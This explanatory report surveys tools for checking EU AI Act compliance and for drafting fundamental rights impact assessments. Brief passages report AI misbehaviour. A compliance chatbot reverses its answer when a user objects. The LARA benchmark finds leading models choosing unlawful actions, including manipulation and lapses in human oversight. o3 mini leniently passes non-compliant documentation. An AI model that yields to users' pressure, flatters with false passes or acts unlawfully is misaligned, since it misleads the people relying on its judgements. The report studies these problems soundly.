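Marino and Lane argue that manual checks will fail even when a firm can afford them, because the system may have changed by the time the experts finish. If the hiring firm revised its chatbot every month, a €3,000 review each time would cost €36,000 a year. The Act doesn't require a new conformity assessment after every small revision, so the firm would probably skip most of these reviews and not notice if a revision made the chatbot worse.

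### Most checkers rely on the user's answers

*An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) found 45 tools that offer to check compliance with the EU AI Act and studied 12 closely. Eight were questionnaires, two were chatbots, and only two analysed technical material such as test results or model documentation. One questionnaire had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026.

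Ten of the 12 tools could help users work out whether a use is prohibited or high-risk. Only four or five covered each of Articles 9 to 15, which contain the main duties for high-risk systems, such as risk management and human oversight. Tao and colleagues suggest that many tools stop where compliance starts to require evidence, because a few questions can't establish how a company tests its system.

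They also collected 48 reports by giving the eight questionnaires six invented cases, including a tool for screening CVs. The average report length ranged from 46 words for one questionnaire to 1,023 for another. On average, 65% of the sentences in a report contained a hedge such as "may". Some hedging is reasonable, but the reports often didn't identify the missing fact that would settle the question. Tao and colleagues conclude that the questionnaires are useful only for early orientation and could create a false sense of compliance.

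A questionnaire also can't detect a wrong answer. If the hiring firm ticks a box to confirm that it has tested for bias, the tool can't check whether it did. One of the chatbots wrongly classified a system as prohibited, then correctly changed its answer to high-risk when the user objected. A tool that changes its answer so easily might also do so when the user is wrong.

### Fixed rules: Compliance Cards

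Compliance Cards replace the questionnaire with three kinds of structured record, which different organisations fill in.

| Card | What it describes | Who should fill it in | In the hiring example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project card | The whole system and its purpose | The system's provider | The hiring firm |
| Data card | A dataset used for training or testing | The dataset's supplier | A company that sells sample application letters |
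| Model card (separate from the ordinary kind) | A model inside the system | The model's supplier | The company that trained the language model |

Marino and colleagues divided the information this way because each organisation knows its own part best. The organisations can fill in their cards at different times without contacting one another. This would suit the hiring firm, which has no contact with its model's developer.

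Each card is a list of attributes with values, ideally yes, no or a number from a fixed set. The templates use a format that suppliers can add to their existing model cards on Hugging Face. A program applies if-then rules to the cards. It first uses the project card to determine which parts of the Act apply, based on facts such as the system's purpose and whether it is on the EU market. It then checks all the cards against those parts.

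Suppose a model's card lists tests of how well the model corrects grammar, but none of how well it assesses people. The table shows how a simplified, invented version of the rules applies to two projects that use this model.

| Rule | Spelling tool | Screening chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Does the Act apply to the project? | Yes | Yes |
| Is the use prohibited? | No | No |
| Is the use high-risk? | No, so skip the high-risk rules | Yes, so apply the high-risk rules |
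| Do the cards list tests that suit the purpose? | Not checked | No |
| Result | Pass | Fail |

The model and its card are the same in both columns. To pass, the firm could choose another model or run the missing tests itself. The program gives an answer immediately, so the firm could also compare its project card with the cards of 20 candidate models before downloading any.

The example also shows the flaw in RegCheckAI, an earlier web application that purportedly determined compliance from a Hugging Face model card alone. The card doesn't include the project's purpose, so a program that reads only the card has to give the same answer in both columns. Marino and colleagues call this approach incomplete for many projects and report that RegCheckAI appears to have shut down.

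Compliance Cards accept only yes, no or a number, so an entry such as "Underperforms on some dialects of English" doesn't fit unless somebody decides how large a performance gap is acceptable. The cards also depend on suppliers to fill them in, and few developers describe risks even on ordinary model cards. Marino and colleagues suggest that a language model could fill in the cards from existing documents, but it couldn't supply results for tests that nobody has run.

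Marino and colleagues didn't measure how often the program gives the right answer, and left this for future work. No later evaluation of the cards appears to have been published. The closest substitute is a test of the fixed rules that *Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) sets out for systems built on generative AI. Their program applies 43 pass-or-fail criteria before a company releases a new version and while the system is in use.

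Paul and Nandy tried the program on two company systems, a high-risk advisory chatbot and a content generator with fewer legal duties. It took about 75% less labour than a manual expert audit and found everything the audit had found, including three violations that could lead to penalties. Two systems are too few to establish how accurate the program is in general. The comparison also couldn't reveal any problem that the experts had missed, because it used their audit as the standard.

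The hardest part of writing such rules is turning a vague legal standard into a number. For example, the Act requires "appropriate" robustness, which a program can't check until someone chooses a threshold. Paul and Nandy require the provider to record and justify each threshold so that an auditor can disagree with it. To check for bias, their program repeats a request with one demographic detail changed and compares eight measurable features of the answers. The hiring firm could do something similar by changing only the dialect of a cover letter.

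Paul and Nandy's program also responds to changes in the system, which a card can't do by itself. They describe a chatbot whose rate of made-up answers rises from 4% to 9% after its developers update the documents it uses. The model hasn't changed, so its card still looks correct. A change to the documents triggers a new assessment under their rules.

Some of the 43 criteria are much weaker than this. One checks whether the model's provider has published a machine-readable summary of the training data, but a summary full of mistakes could meet it.

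### Benchmarks: COMPL-AI

COMPL-AI tests the model itself instead of relying on a supplier's answers. In *COMPL-AI Framework*, Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024) started from six ethical principles in the Act's preamble and collected the provisions that relate to each. They translated these provisions into technical requirements, then looked for benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) that could test a model against them. The table gives four examples.

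| What the Act asks for | Technical requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|
| An appropriate level of robustness (Article 15) | The model should cope with variation in its input | Ask general-knowledge questions with dialect, spelling mistakes or different wording, and see whether accuracy falls |
| Telling people that they are dealing with AI (Article 50) | The model should not claim to be human | Ask whether it is human in 74 invented scenarios, some of them misleading |
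| Documentation of potentially discriminatory effects (Annex IV) | The model should judge people fairly | See whether its judgement of a person's income depends on their sex |
| Output that deployers can interpret (Article 13) | The model should recognise when it may be wrong | Compare its confidence with how often it is right |

The first test is the most relevant to the hiring firm, since it includes dialect. But it measures whether the model still answers general-knowledge questions correctly, so it can't detect prejudice against people who write in dialect.

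Guldimann and colleagues tested 12 language models, nine open and three closed. They converted every result to a score between 0 and 1 and averaged the scores. GPT-4 Turbo had the highest average, 0.84, and Mistral-7B and Llama 2-7B had the lowest, 0.72. Every model scored 0.68 or lower for diversity, non-discrimination and fairness, and 0.96 or higher for social and environmental well-being.

An average can hide a serious weakness. Mistral-7B scored only 0.40 for technical robustness and safety, but its overall score was 0.72 because it did well in other categories, including 0.99 for privacy and data governance. Every model received full marks for protecting personal data because the test couldn't detect memorisation in any of them. Without the privacy category, Mistral-7B's average would fall to 0.66.

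These scores can't establish that a model complies with the Act. The Act doesn't specify a passing score for any benchmark, and Guldimann and colleagues warn against treating their results as legally binding. They used a simple average because the Act doesn't rank its requirements, but the Act also doesn't let a company make up for failing one requirement, such as fairness, by doing well on another. According to *Does Your Model Comply With the AI Act?* (2024), LatticeFlow, the company that helped develop COMPL-AI, has no legal standing to interpret the Act.

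Several requirements also resist testing:

- Human oversight depends on the system and the people using it, so Guldimann and colleagues derived no requirement for the model from this principle.
- Corrigibility, meaning how easily people can correct or reverse an outcome, had no clear technical definition or benchmark.
- Explainability had no adequate tests, and a model's own explanation of its answer is often unreliable.
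- The suitability of training data was impossible to check because the researchers had no access to the data.
- Watermarking, a way of marking text so that software can recognise it as AI-generated, received a score of zero for every model because none had it built in.

The first of these matters most to the hiring firm because no test of the model can show whether a recruiter really reviews the chatbot's rejections.

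ETH Zurich, INSAIT and LatticeFlow AI are replacing the 2024 version of *COMPL-AI*. The public files list 27 benchmarks, although the introduction gives the number as 23. Nine measure general abilities such as mathematics and coding, four measure bias or fairness, and none cover privacy, copyright or watermarking. The developers plan to cover more of the Act's requirements, add risks alongside them, and include the safety and security chapter of the Code of Practice. They warn that scores from the old and new versions aren't comparable, so a catalogue should record the versions of both the test and the model.

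COMPL-AI can produce useful risk records even though it can't determine compliance. INSAIT reports that versions of DeepSeek's models derived from Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 produced less toxic content than the original models. A catalogue could attach this result to the derived models instead of copying the original models' warnings. The hiring firm could also run COMPL-AI on the model it downloaded, since the software is free.

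A newer benchmark, LARA, tests whether models choose lawful actions. *Top AI Models Consistently Break EU Regulations, Study Finds* (Chandler, 2026) reports results from the Aithos Research Foundation, a Dutch non-profit. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, complied with the Act and the EU's data protection law in 54% of scenarios, and Gemini 3.1 Pro complied in 10%. According to SecurityBrief UK, the test used ten scenarios, on topics such as manipulation, emotion inference and failures of human oversight. Ten scenarios can't show how often a model would break the law in ordinary use, but the results suggest that a firm should test what its system does as well as what it answers.

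### Language models that read the documentation

A language model can read ordinary documents, so suppliers don't have to fill in special cards. AIReg-Bench measures how closely language models' judgements of compliance match those of people with legal training.

Real technical documentation is usually confidential, so Marino and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, to generate fictional excerpts. They chose eight high-risk uses, including hiring, dismissal and credit scoring, and five articles of the Act, covering risk management, data, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. The model generated three excerpts for each combination of use and article, 120 in total. The researchers steered a third towards compliance and the rest towards a subtle violation.

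Three people from a team of six law students, law graduates and qualified lawyers read each excerpt and rated the probability that it showed compliance, from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). They spent about 20 minutes on each excerpt. They also rated how realistic the excerpts were, and the median rating was 4 out of 5.

The annotators often disagreed. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.651, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Marino and colleagues call this moderate and too low for strong conclusions. Much of the disagreement came from one unusually strict annotator and one unusually lenient one, and without them alpha would have been 0.786. In the most extreme case, an excerpt about risk management in credit scoring received scores of 1, 5 and 5. If trained readers can't agree on whether a document shows compliance, software has no clear right answer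 to reproduce.

Marino and colleagues then gave ten language models the same task and compared each model's score with the median of the three human scores. The table gives the results for four of the models. Weighted kappa measures agreement beyond chance and counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. A value of 1 again means perfect agreement.

| Model | Weighted kappa | Same score as the median | Higher than the median | Lower than the median |
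|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.863 | 60.0% | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5 | 0.849 | 57.5% | 16.7% | 25.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.775 | 52.5% | 42.5% | 5.0% |
| o3 mini | 0.624 | 44.2% | 54.2% | 1.7% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro came within one point of the human median on all but seven excerpts. Its kappa of 0.863 can't be compared with the annotators' alpha of 0.651, because the two are different measures and a median of three scores is steadier than one person's score. In a fairer test on 60 excerpts, Marino and colleagues checked whether a model could stand in for an individual annotator. Gemini 2.5 Pro could replace all three annotators, GPT-5 and Grok 4 could each replace two, and the other seven models could replace none.

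The most worrying result is that o3 mini rated more than half of the excerpts as more compliant than the human median. Marino and Lane argue that a false pass is especially harmful because the company then has no reason to fix the problem. When Marino and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to be critical, it became less lenient on average, but its agreement with the human scores fell from 0.775 to 0.722. Agreement was even lower, at 0.654, when they withheld the text of the law. A firm that uses a language model to check compliance should therefore give it the relevant article of the law, and should find out whether the model tends to be lenient before trusting a pass.

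All these models date from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones may well do better, but no AIReg-Bench results for 2026 models appear to have been published. Newer studies mostly measure something else. *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026), for instance, provides a dataset for testing whether software can identify a system's risk level, which is an earlier and easier step than checking compliance. *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (2026) describes a tool that uses a system's documents to work out what the Act requires of it, but does not claim to establish compliance.

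*Evaluating GenAI for automated EU AI Act compliance against human experts* (Cappelli, 2026) comes closest to the hiring firm's situation. The study tested a language model that could look up legal texts, and one of the cases was algorithmic hiring. Experts found the tool useful for preparing for an audit. It identified the core legal duties well but was weaker on highly technical questions and on questions that involved more than one law. The firm would face both kinds of question, since it would have to judge a test of dialect bias and comply with employment and data protection law.

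Results on real documentation are less encouraging than those on invented excerpts, though they come from older models. *Simplifying software compliance* (2025) compared the judgements of software and legal experts on the documents of openly available high-risk systems. ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, had important problems, while the judgements of DoXpert, an existing compliance tool, correlated moderately with those of the experts.

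Real documents may also be harder to check because they leave things out. For AIReg-Bench, Marino and colleagues told GPT-4.1 mini not to create violations that consisted of lies or missing details in the documentation. This made the task clearer, because every violation was in the system the text described. But even a perfect score on AIReg-Bench wouldn't show that a model can spot a false or incomplete document.

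### What a pass means

The three methods check different things, and the hiring firm's dialect problem could escape each of them.

| Method | What a pass shows | How the dialect problem could escape |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance Cards | The cards contain the answers that the rules require | The supplier recorded that it had tested for bias, but used only standard English |
| COMPL-AI | The model scored well on the chosen tests | No test involved judging a cover letter |
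| A language model reading documents | The text describes something that resembles compliance | The firm described a dialect test that it never ran |

COMPL-AI depends least on trust because anyone with access to the model can repeat its tests, but Guldimann and colleagues had to take some scores for closed models from the companies' reports or official evaluations. A good score also can't show whether a firm has accurately described the rest of its system, such as its instructions or human reviewers.

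False documents can make an accurate checker much less useful. In an invented example, 70 of 100 systems comply with the law and 30 don't. A checker passes 90% of the documents that describe a compliant system and catches 80% of those that describe a violation. If every document is true, the checker passes 63 compliant systems and 6 noncompliant ones, so about 9% of its passes are wrong.

Now suppose that 10 of the 30 non-compliant systems have documents that falsely describe a compliant system. The checker passes 9 of these, along with 4 of the other 20. About 17% of its passes are now wrong, although it judges documents as well as it did before. Developers may also learn which phrases make a checker more likely to pass a document and write theirs accordingly, a risk that Marino and colleagues raise in *AIReg-Bench*.

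### How could anyone verify the records?

Marino and Lane describe verifying information from outside suppliers as an open problem, especially if the supplier won't give anyone access to the model or data. Researchers have proposed partial solutions.

One option is for a third party to run the tests and sign the results. Marino and colleagues describe a Hugging Face feature that does this. The developer requests an evaluation, which runs on servers that Hugging Face controls, and receives digitally signed results to add to the model card. A digital signature is a code that lets readers confirm who issued a result and that nobody has altered it since. The hiring firm would then have to trust Hugging Face rather than the developer, and would still need to confirm that it had downloaded the version Hugging Face tested.

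A supplier that keeps its model secret could use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving a statement without revealing the information behind it. The supplier could then prove that the model reached a certain level of accuracy or fairness on a test while keeping its parameters hidden. Marino and colleagues warn that such proofs may be slow to produce. The proofs also show only that the calculation was correct, so a supplier could still choose an easy test.

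A third option is to generate the records automatically, as Paul and Nandy's program does. For each check, the program writes a record that names the relevant article and stores it in a log designed to reveal tampering. This makes it harder for a firm to report a test it never ran. But the firm still runs the program and chooses the thresholds, so an outsider would need to review those choices.

None of these methods can verify that people do what the documents describe. If the hiring firm writes that a recruiter reviews every rejection, an auditor could choose 20 rejected applications at random and look for evidence of a review, such as notes or a changed score. If recruiters had skipped half of the reviews, the auditor would almost certainly find at least one missing. If they had skipped 10%, the auditor would still have an 88% chance of finding one. Software could choose the applications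 and search for the notes, but someone would have to ask the recruiters whether they had read the letters.

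## What can model-level records add to an impact assessment?

A model-level risk record can help an organisation describe what might go wrong when it uses an AI system. The organisation still has to find out whom a mistake would affect, how badly, and what those people could do about it.

### The six parts of a fundamental rights impact assessment

Suppose a city council buys the screening chatbot from a vendor. Because the council is a public body, the EU AI Act's *Article 27* requires it to assess the chatbot's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. The duty also covers private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. The article lists six things the assessment must contain.

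| Part | What the council might write | What a model record could add |
|---|---|---|
| (a) The process in which it will use the system, in line with the intended purpose | The chatbot scores applications before a recruiter reads them | A developer's warning against using the model for hiring |
| (b) How long and how often it will use the system | For every vacancy, starting in March | Nothing |
| (c) The groups of people likely to be affected | Applicants, including those who write in a second language | A hint about a group the council had overlooked |
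| (d) The specific risks of harm to those groups | Qualified second-language writers may lose interviews | A known weakness to investigate |
| (e) Human oversight | A recruiter reviews every rejection | A type of mistake for the recruiter to look for |
| (f) What happens if the harm occurs, including internal governance and complaints | Who can switch the chatbot off, and how an applicant can complain | Almost nothing |

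Model records are most useful for part (d), where the council has to take into account the information that the vendor provides under Article 13, mainly the instructions for use. Article 27 doesn't mention model cards or public catalogues, but the council can use them to check the instructions. If a published test found that the model underrates second-language writers and the instructions don't mention it, the council can ask whether the vendor tested for this. The council first needs to know which model the chatbot uses. Article 27 doesn't give it a right to that information, so it should ask for the contract to state the model's name and version.

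For part (d), the council would need its own estimate of harm, like the 56 extra wrongful rejections in the invented hiring-firm example. Copying "underperforms on second-language text" from a record would not be enough, because that phrase describes a model and the law requires the assessment to cover specific harm to the people in part (c).

The council also has to update the assessment if any of the six parts changes or goes out of date. A new model inside the chatbot could change the risks in part (d), even though the model isn't one of the six parts. If the council has recorded which model version and which test each risk came from, it can see what to check again instead of repeating the whole analysis or guessing.

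The EU AI Act lets the council rely, in "similar cases", on an earlier assessment or one the provider has already done. A vendor could therefore offer the same assessment to every council that buys its chatbot. Article 27 doesn't define "similar". Two councils could use the same chatbot with the same settings, but if one receives four times as many applications from second-language writers, the same fault will harm far more people at that council.

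### The official template

The AI Office has to produce a template for these assessments, but by early December 2026 it had published only a draft. According to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, the draft came out on 16 November 2026, and anyone can comment until 15 January 2027. The draft follows the six parts of Article 27. The AI Office wrote it with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights and added a draft notice on who has to do an assessment and when.

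Once the template is final, deployers will have to use it and send the completed form to the national authority that supervises them. The Commission also plans an online version. The duty begins in December 2027, so the council has about a year to prepare.

Many organisations already have to do a data protection impact assessment when they process personal data. Under the original Article 27, where that assessment already met some of the obligations, the new assessment had to "complement" it. The text as amended in July 2026, available on EUR-Lex, the EU's online law library, instead lets the deployer refer to the relevant sections of the data protection assessment or copy them in, and the template has to allow for this.

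The change should save some repeated writing, but it doesn't let the council skip any of the six parts. If its data protection assessment explains how it stores application letters but not whether the chatbot scores them fairly, the council still has to write about fairness. It also has to keep both documents current, because an outdated statement about the model in one would make the other wrong too.

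Some organisations may prefer to do both assessments in one document. The *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, a 64-page combined form, has a section for describing and analysing the AI system, where a model record would fit. Another section is for the opinions of the people whose data the organisation uses, which a model record does not contain.

### Other laws that require an impact assessment

The private hiring firm doesn't have to do a fundamental rights impact assessment, but it probably has to do a data protection one. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires it when a use of personal data is likely to pose a high risk to people, as scoring job applicants by computer probably does. The table compares the EU's two assessments with three from North America.

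| Assessment | Who has to do it | Status | Does it ask about the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fundamental rights impact assessment (EU) | Public bodies and certain private deployers of high-risk systems | Begins in December 2027 | Not directly |
| Data protection impact assessment (EU) | Any organisation whose use of personal data is likely to pose a high risk | In force since 2018 | No, it asks about the use of the data |
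| Algorithmic Impact Assessment (Canada) | Federal bodies that automate decisions about people | In force since 2019 | Partly: for example, whether the algorithm is secret or hard to explain |
| AI impact assessment under memorandum M-25-21 (US) | Federal agencies that use "high-impact" AI | Issued in April 2025, with a year to comply | Yes, it covers the model's capability and the quality of the data |
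| Impact assessment under the 2024 AI law (Colorado) | Deployers of high-risk systems, including private employers | Postponed in 2025 until June 2026 | It asked for the system's known limitations |

A model-level catalogue would fit the US federal assessment best, because an agency has to judge whether the model is capable enough for the job. Canada's assessment is a questionnaire that places a system in one of four impact levels, with stricter requirements at higher levels. Many of its questions are about the decision and the people it affects, so the same model could be placed at different levels in two projects.

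As passed in 2024, Colorado's law also required developers to give deployers the information needed for the assessment. Legislators postponed the law partly to give themselves time to revise it, so an employer there should check the current text.

### Rating the effect on people's rights

After finding a risk, the council has to decide how serious it is. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024) traces the origin of the duty to carry out this assessment and sets out the main elements of a possible template. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) is a later note that gives EU-funded researchers expert advice, not official EU guidance. It separates a first stage of planning, scoping and identifying risks from a second stage of analysing and managing them. Model records belong mostly to the first stage.

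*Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Commission's method rates likelihood and severity for each right on four levels, without using numerical scores or averaging the results across rights.

Averages are best avoided because they can hide a serious risk. Suppose the council finds a very high risk to non-discrimination and low risks to privacy, freedom of expression and the right to a remedy. The average would look fairly low, although the chatbot might be turning away qualified people because of how they write. COMPL-AI's overall scores had the same problem.

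A model record could help the council rate the likelihood of discrimination if the council also tests the chatbot. The record would be of little help in rating severity, which depends on matters such as whether a rejected applicant can apply again and how many other jobs are nearby.

Free software can help an organisation keep track of these ratings. *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights* (Rijo, 2026) describes a desktop program from the Catalan data protection authority that rates four risk indicators for each right affected. The quality of the ratings depends on the council's reasons for choosing them.

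### How RiskRAG drafts a risk report

RiskRAG, the program that drafts risk reports from model cards and incidents, provides the best direct evidence of what model-level records could add. Rao and colleagues designed its reports with 16 AI developers, who wanted them to include specific uses, practical advice and a clear order of importance.

RiskRAG compares a model's description with descriptions of other models and with incident reports, then retrieves the most similar ones. This assumes that similar models have similar faults, which is reasonable when they share training data or a parent model. But the connection between a model and a retrieved incident can be loose. For example, an incident in which people reportedly used Meta's LLaMA to create sexually explicit chatbots matched versions of Llama, but also Falcon-7b and Phi-2, which other organisations developed.

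Next, GPT-4o extracts risks from the retrieved texts, rewrites them as short phrases, and adapts them to the new model. For example, it might change "underrepresents cultures using non-English languages" to "underrepresents cultures using non-Chinese languages" if the new model was trained mainly on Chinese text. The adapted risk is a sensible guess, but it looks the same as a fault that somebody observed.

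The program then links the risks to possible uses. These come from ExploreGen, an earlier tool by Herdel and colleagues (2024) that uses a language model to imagine how people might use a technology. Each use has five parts:

- the domain, such as employment;
- the purpose;
- the capability involved;
- who deploys the system;
- whom the system affects.

ExploreGen covers 46 domains, and RiskRAG keeps the four uses it rates most likely. For a general-purpose language model, hiring might not be among them. The council already knows how it wants to use the chatbot, so it should enter that use instead.

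Finally, RiskRAG ranks the risks, placing a risk higher if it applies to more of the example uses or comes from a real incident. In one example, leaking personal data ranks above repeating biases in the training data because only the leak came from an incident. Rao and colleagues call this a simple initial method. The method would suit a developer who doesn't know how people will use a model, but it could mislead the council, since a risk that matters only in hiring would apply to just one of the four uses. RiskRAG also retrieves advice from the model cards on reducing each risk.

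### How accurate are the drafts?

To test the first two steps, Rao and colleagues took the most downloaded tenth of their 2,672 model cards. Of these 267 cards, 215 contained identifiable risks. RiskRAG suggested risks from each model's description alone. A program then compared the suggestions with the risks on the real card, counting two phrases as a match if their meanings were similar enough.

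Recall is the share of the card's risks that RiskRAG found, and precision is the share of its suggestions that matched the card. The table gives the average of each for the version the researchers used in their later studies. The last column applies these averages to an imaginary card with eight risks.

| Similar cards retrieved | Recall | Precision | Suggestions for a card with eight risks |
|---|---|---|---|
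| 5 | 0.71 | 0.32 | About 18, of which 6 match |
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.20 | About 30, of which 6 match |
| 15 | 0.78 | 0.15 | About 42, of which 6 match |

The researchers chose ten cards as a compromise between covering more risks and keeping the list from getting very long. Going from five cards to ten would add about 12 suggestions in this example but find, on average, only a third of an additional risk.

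Four out of five suggestions didn't match the real card, but Rao and colleagues argue that many of them were still right. Model cards leave a lot out, so a correct suggestion counts as a mistake if the developer didn't list it. For the ten most downloaded models, the researchers read the suggestions themselves and found most of the extra ones relevant. The card for Google's flan-t5-large, for example, mentioned bias and harmful content, and RiskRAG added made-up answers, misinformation and unsupported languages. Other mismatches were the same risk worded slightly differently, or risks of a particular use, which can be removed in a later step that the test did not include.

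This is a fair defence of the low precision, but it also weakens the recall figure. If popular cards are incomplete, finding 75% of the risks they list doesn't mean finding 75% of a model's risks. A prejudice that no developer has written about would be missing from both RiskRAG's sources and the cards used to score its answers.

A risk may also be relevant to a model without being particular to it. Three of the researchers rated the risks for eight models and gave them an average of 4.75 out of 5 for relevance to "the model and its type". Almost any language model can make up answers, so a program could score well by repeating well-known risks of language models. RiskRAG also sometimes makes plain errors, such as warning that a model could create misleading images when it could only read images and write text about them.

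Low precision takes up an assessor's time. If the council got 30 suggestions and spent ten minutes on each, sorting them would take five hours. That might be worthwhile if one of them revealed a serious problem, but testing all 30 would take far longer, and an official short of time might paste them into the form without checking them.

### What the user studies tested

In the first study, 50 developers considered a chatbot for ranking pre-interview tests or for filtering job applicants. Each wrote an email asking a manager to approve a model, with reasons for using it and an honest account of its risks. They also rated a RiskRAG report on one model and the risk sections of the original model card for another, and 74% preferred RiskRAG reports to the risk sections of original cards.

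| What the developers rated, out of 5 | Original model card | RiskRAG |
|---|---|---|
| Covers a wide range of risks | 3.40 | 4.46 |
| Offers clear ways to reduce risks | 3.08 | 4.08 |
| Easy to understand | 3.75 | 4.17 |
| Relevant to the use in the task | 4.04 | 4.27 |

The first two differences were statistically significant, but the last two weren't. An impact assessment most needs relevance to the use, so this is the weakest result for the council's purposes. Rao and colleagues acknowledge it and suggest combining RiskRAG with Farsight, a tool that generates risks for specific applications but doesn't distinguish between models.

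All 50 participants were men under 40 in the United States. This matters more for judging whether a report covers the right harms than for judging whether it is clear, because people who have rarely faced discrimination in hiring may not notice when a report leaves that harm out.

The second study involved 38 developers, 40 designers and 37 media professionals. They chose between two models for describing photographs on a news website, or between two for producing subtitles. They made an initial choice, read about a past incident, read a risk report on each model, and could then change their choice. Everyone did this once with the original model cards and once with RiskRAG.

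With RiskRAG, developers identified more risks, proposed more ways to reduce them, and explained their choices better. Designers also identified more risks and gave better explanations. Media professionals' explanations scored higher too, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Three of the researchers did the scoring and agreed closely with one another.

The preference for RiskRAG was weaker than in the first study, with 58% of developers, 63% of designers and 70% of media professionals favouring it. The developers' 58% is about 22 of 38 people, too few to rule out an even split.

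Rao and colleagues also report that RiskRAG made people more cautious. Developers and media professionals became less confident in their choices after reading either kind of report, and the drop was larger with RiskRAG, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. Their comments are more persuasive evidence of caution. One developer planned to train the team on handling sensitive information, and a media professional wanted to test the larger model for bias in diverse settings.

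The researchers deliberately picked pairs of models with no clear right answer, which let them study how people reasoned but not measure whether RiskRAG led anyone to a better model. Nobody in either study filled in a real impact assessment, sent one to an authority, or checked the suggested risks against a working system. The media professionals were potential users of the systems, but the studies didn't ask job applicants how a hiring chatbot might affect them. Participants could therefore have preferred a report that left out the most important harm.

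### Should an assessment start with pre-filled text?

RiskRAG drafts a report about a model, and turning such drafts into impact assessments would take little extra work. Rao and colleagues suggest that better model cards could become a foundation for these assessments. Bogucka and colleagues, from the same research group, published two papers on impact assessments in 2024. One presents a template that the team designed with AI practitioners and compliance experts, and the other proposes a way to pre-fill impact assessment reports.

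The case for pre-filling is strongest when the assessor knows little about AI. Even researchers find it hard to predict how their systems will affect people. A council official filling in a blank "specific risks of harm" box might write about privacy, which is familiar from data protection work, but not consider whether the chatbot can judge a letter written in a second language. RiskRAG helped developers notice more risks, and an official with less technical knowledge might benefit even more, although nobody has tested this.

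But a fluent draft can make an unfinished assessment look complete. Many risk sections in Hugging Face model cards are copied from other cards. The same could happen with impact assessments if every council that bought the same chatbot accepted the same pre-filled text. The supervising authority would then receive hundreds of complete forms and learn little about any particular council.

Borrowed text is also a poor substitute for asking the people affected. Suppose the local job centre gives applicants a sample letter, and dozens of them use nearly the same sentences. The chatbot might treat the repeated wording as a sign that they made no effort. An applicant or a job centre adviser could quickly point this out, but it would not appear on a model card.

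None of Article 27's six parts requires this conversation. According to *Proposing PaFRIA*, which sets out a participatory process for these assessments, Recital 96 in the Act's preamble suggests involving stakeholders. A recital helps to interpret the law but doesn't create a duty, so a council could complete all six parts without speaking to any applicants.

Human rights organisations have sought more participation in the process. ENNHRI (2025), the network of Europe's national human rights institutions, asked the Commission to consult the public meaningfully on the template and to write guidance on carrying out assessments. The consultation that opened in November partly meets the first request, but it covers the template, not the individual systems that will affect people, such as a chatbot that judges their applications. For public bodies that want more help, ECNL's *A Guide to Fundamental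 Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, written with the Danish Institute for Human Rights, divides the work into five phases and includes a questionnaire. Mantelero also devotes a section of the 2026 note to participation.

Pre-filled text would do less damage if the council used it late in the assessment. Someone who reads 30 plausible risks before talking to anyone may ask only about those 30. The council could first ask recruiters, applicants and job centre staff what worries them, and write its own list of risks. It could then compare that list with the generated one and investigate any risks it had missed.

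The form should also show the source of each generated risk, such as a test of this model, a warning about a similar model or an incident involving another product. The council could then mark the risk as confirmed by its own trial, not found in the trial, or untested. Part (c), on who is affected, and part (f), on complaints, should start blank because model records contain very little about either.

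The AI Office could test all this before the duty begins. It invited deployers to express interest by 4 December 2026 in trying the draft template on one of their own systems. It could give some of them a blank form and others a pre-filled one. Researchers could then interview the people affected by each system and count how many of their concerns appeared in the assessment. They could also count how many of the pre-filled risks occurred in trials of the system, and how many the deployers had kept without checking.

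## How do governance platforms connect risks, models and controls?

A governance platform is software that keeps an inventory of an organisation's AI models and systems. It links them to possible risks, and links those risks to controls, which are measures that reduce risk, such as a filter or a human review. It also stores evidence that staff carried out the controls, so that an auditor can check.

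The hiring firm's inventory might show that two systems, the screening chatbot and a spelling tool, use the same language model. The chatbot's entry could link to the risk that it underrates some applicants. That risk could link to a control, which is that a recruiter reviews every rejection, and the control could link to the recruiter's notes. The risk could come from a test of the firm's own model or from a general list, and the two might look the same on screen.

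### A shared vocabulary for risks

IBM's free toolkit *AI Atlas Nexus*, formerly Risk Atlas Nexus, is a public example of how such links work. It builds on IBM's own list of risks, which Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues (2025) present in *AI Risk Atlas*. Each entry defines a risk, explains why it matters, gives a public example if there is one, and points to related risks in other lists.

The tools cover nine lists, including the MIT repository and the Generative AI Profile from NIST. These lists often use different names for the same thing. For example, what IBM calls "hallucination", NIST calls "confabulation". To connect the lists, IBM uses an ontology, a formal vocabulary that defines kinds of things (models, systems, risks, tests, controls) and how they can relate. The facts form a knowledge graph, a network in which each link joins two things, such as a model and its licence or a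 risk and a control. A program can follow the links from a model to its test results, then to a risk, and then to a control.

IBM took much of its risk vocabulary from the AI Risk Ontology, or AIRO. Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues explain in *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) that they based AIRO on the Act and on international risk management standards. They designed it for AI systems and left out the Act's separate rules for general-purpose models, so IBM had to add its own vocabulary for models and their test results.

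Links between risk lists record how closely two risks correspond. The risks can match exactly or closely, one can be broader than the other, or they can be merely related. Software that ignored these distinctions could mislead its users. For example, IBM's entry on hallucination also links to "overreliance", a risk on a list from the software security group OWASP, but a model making things up is a different problem from a recruiter trusting it too much. If the hiring firm's platform treated the two as the same risk, a filter for made-up answers would make it look as though the firm had also dealt with overreliance by its recruiters.

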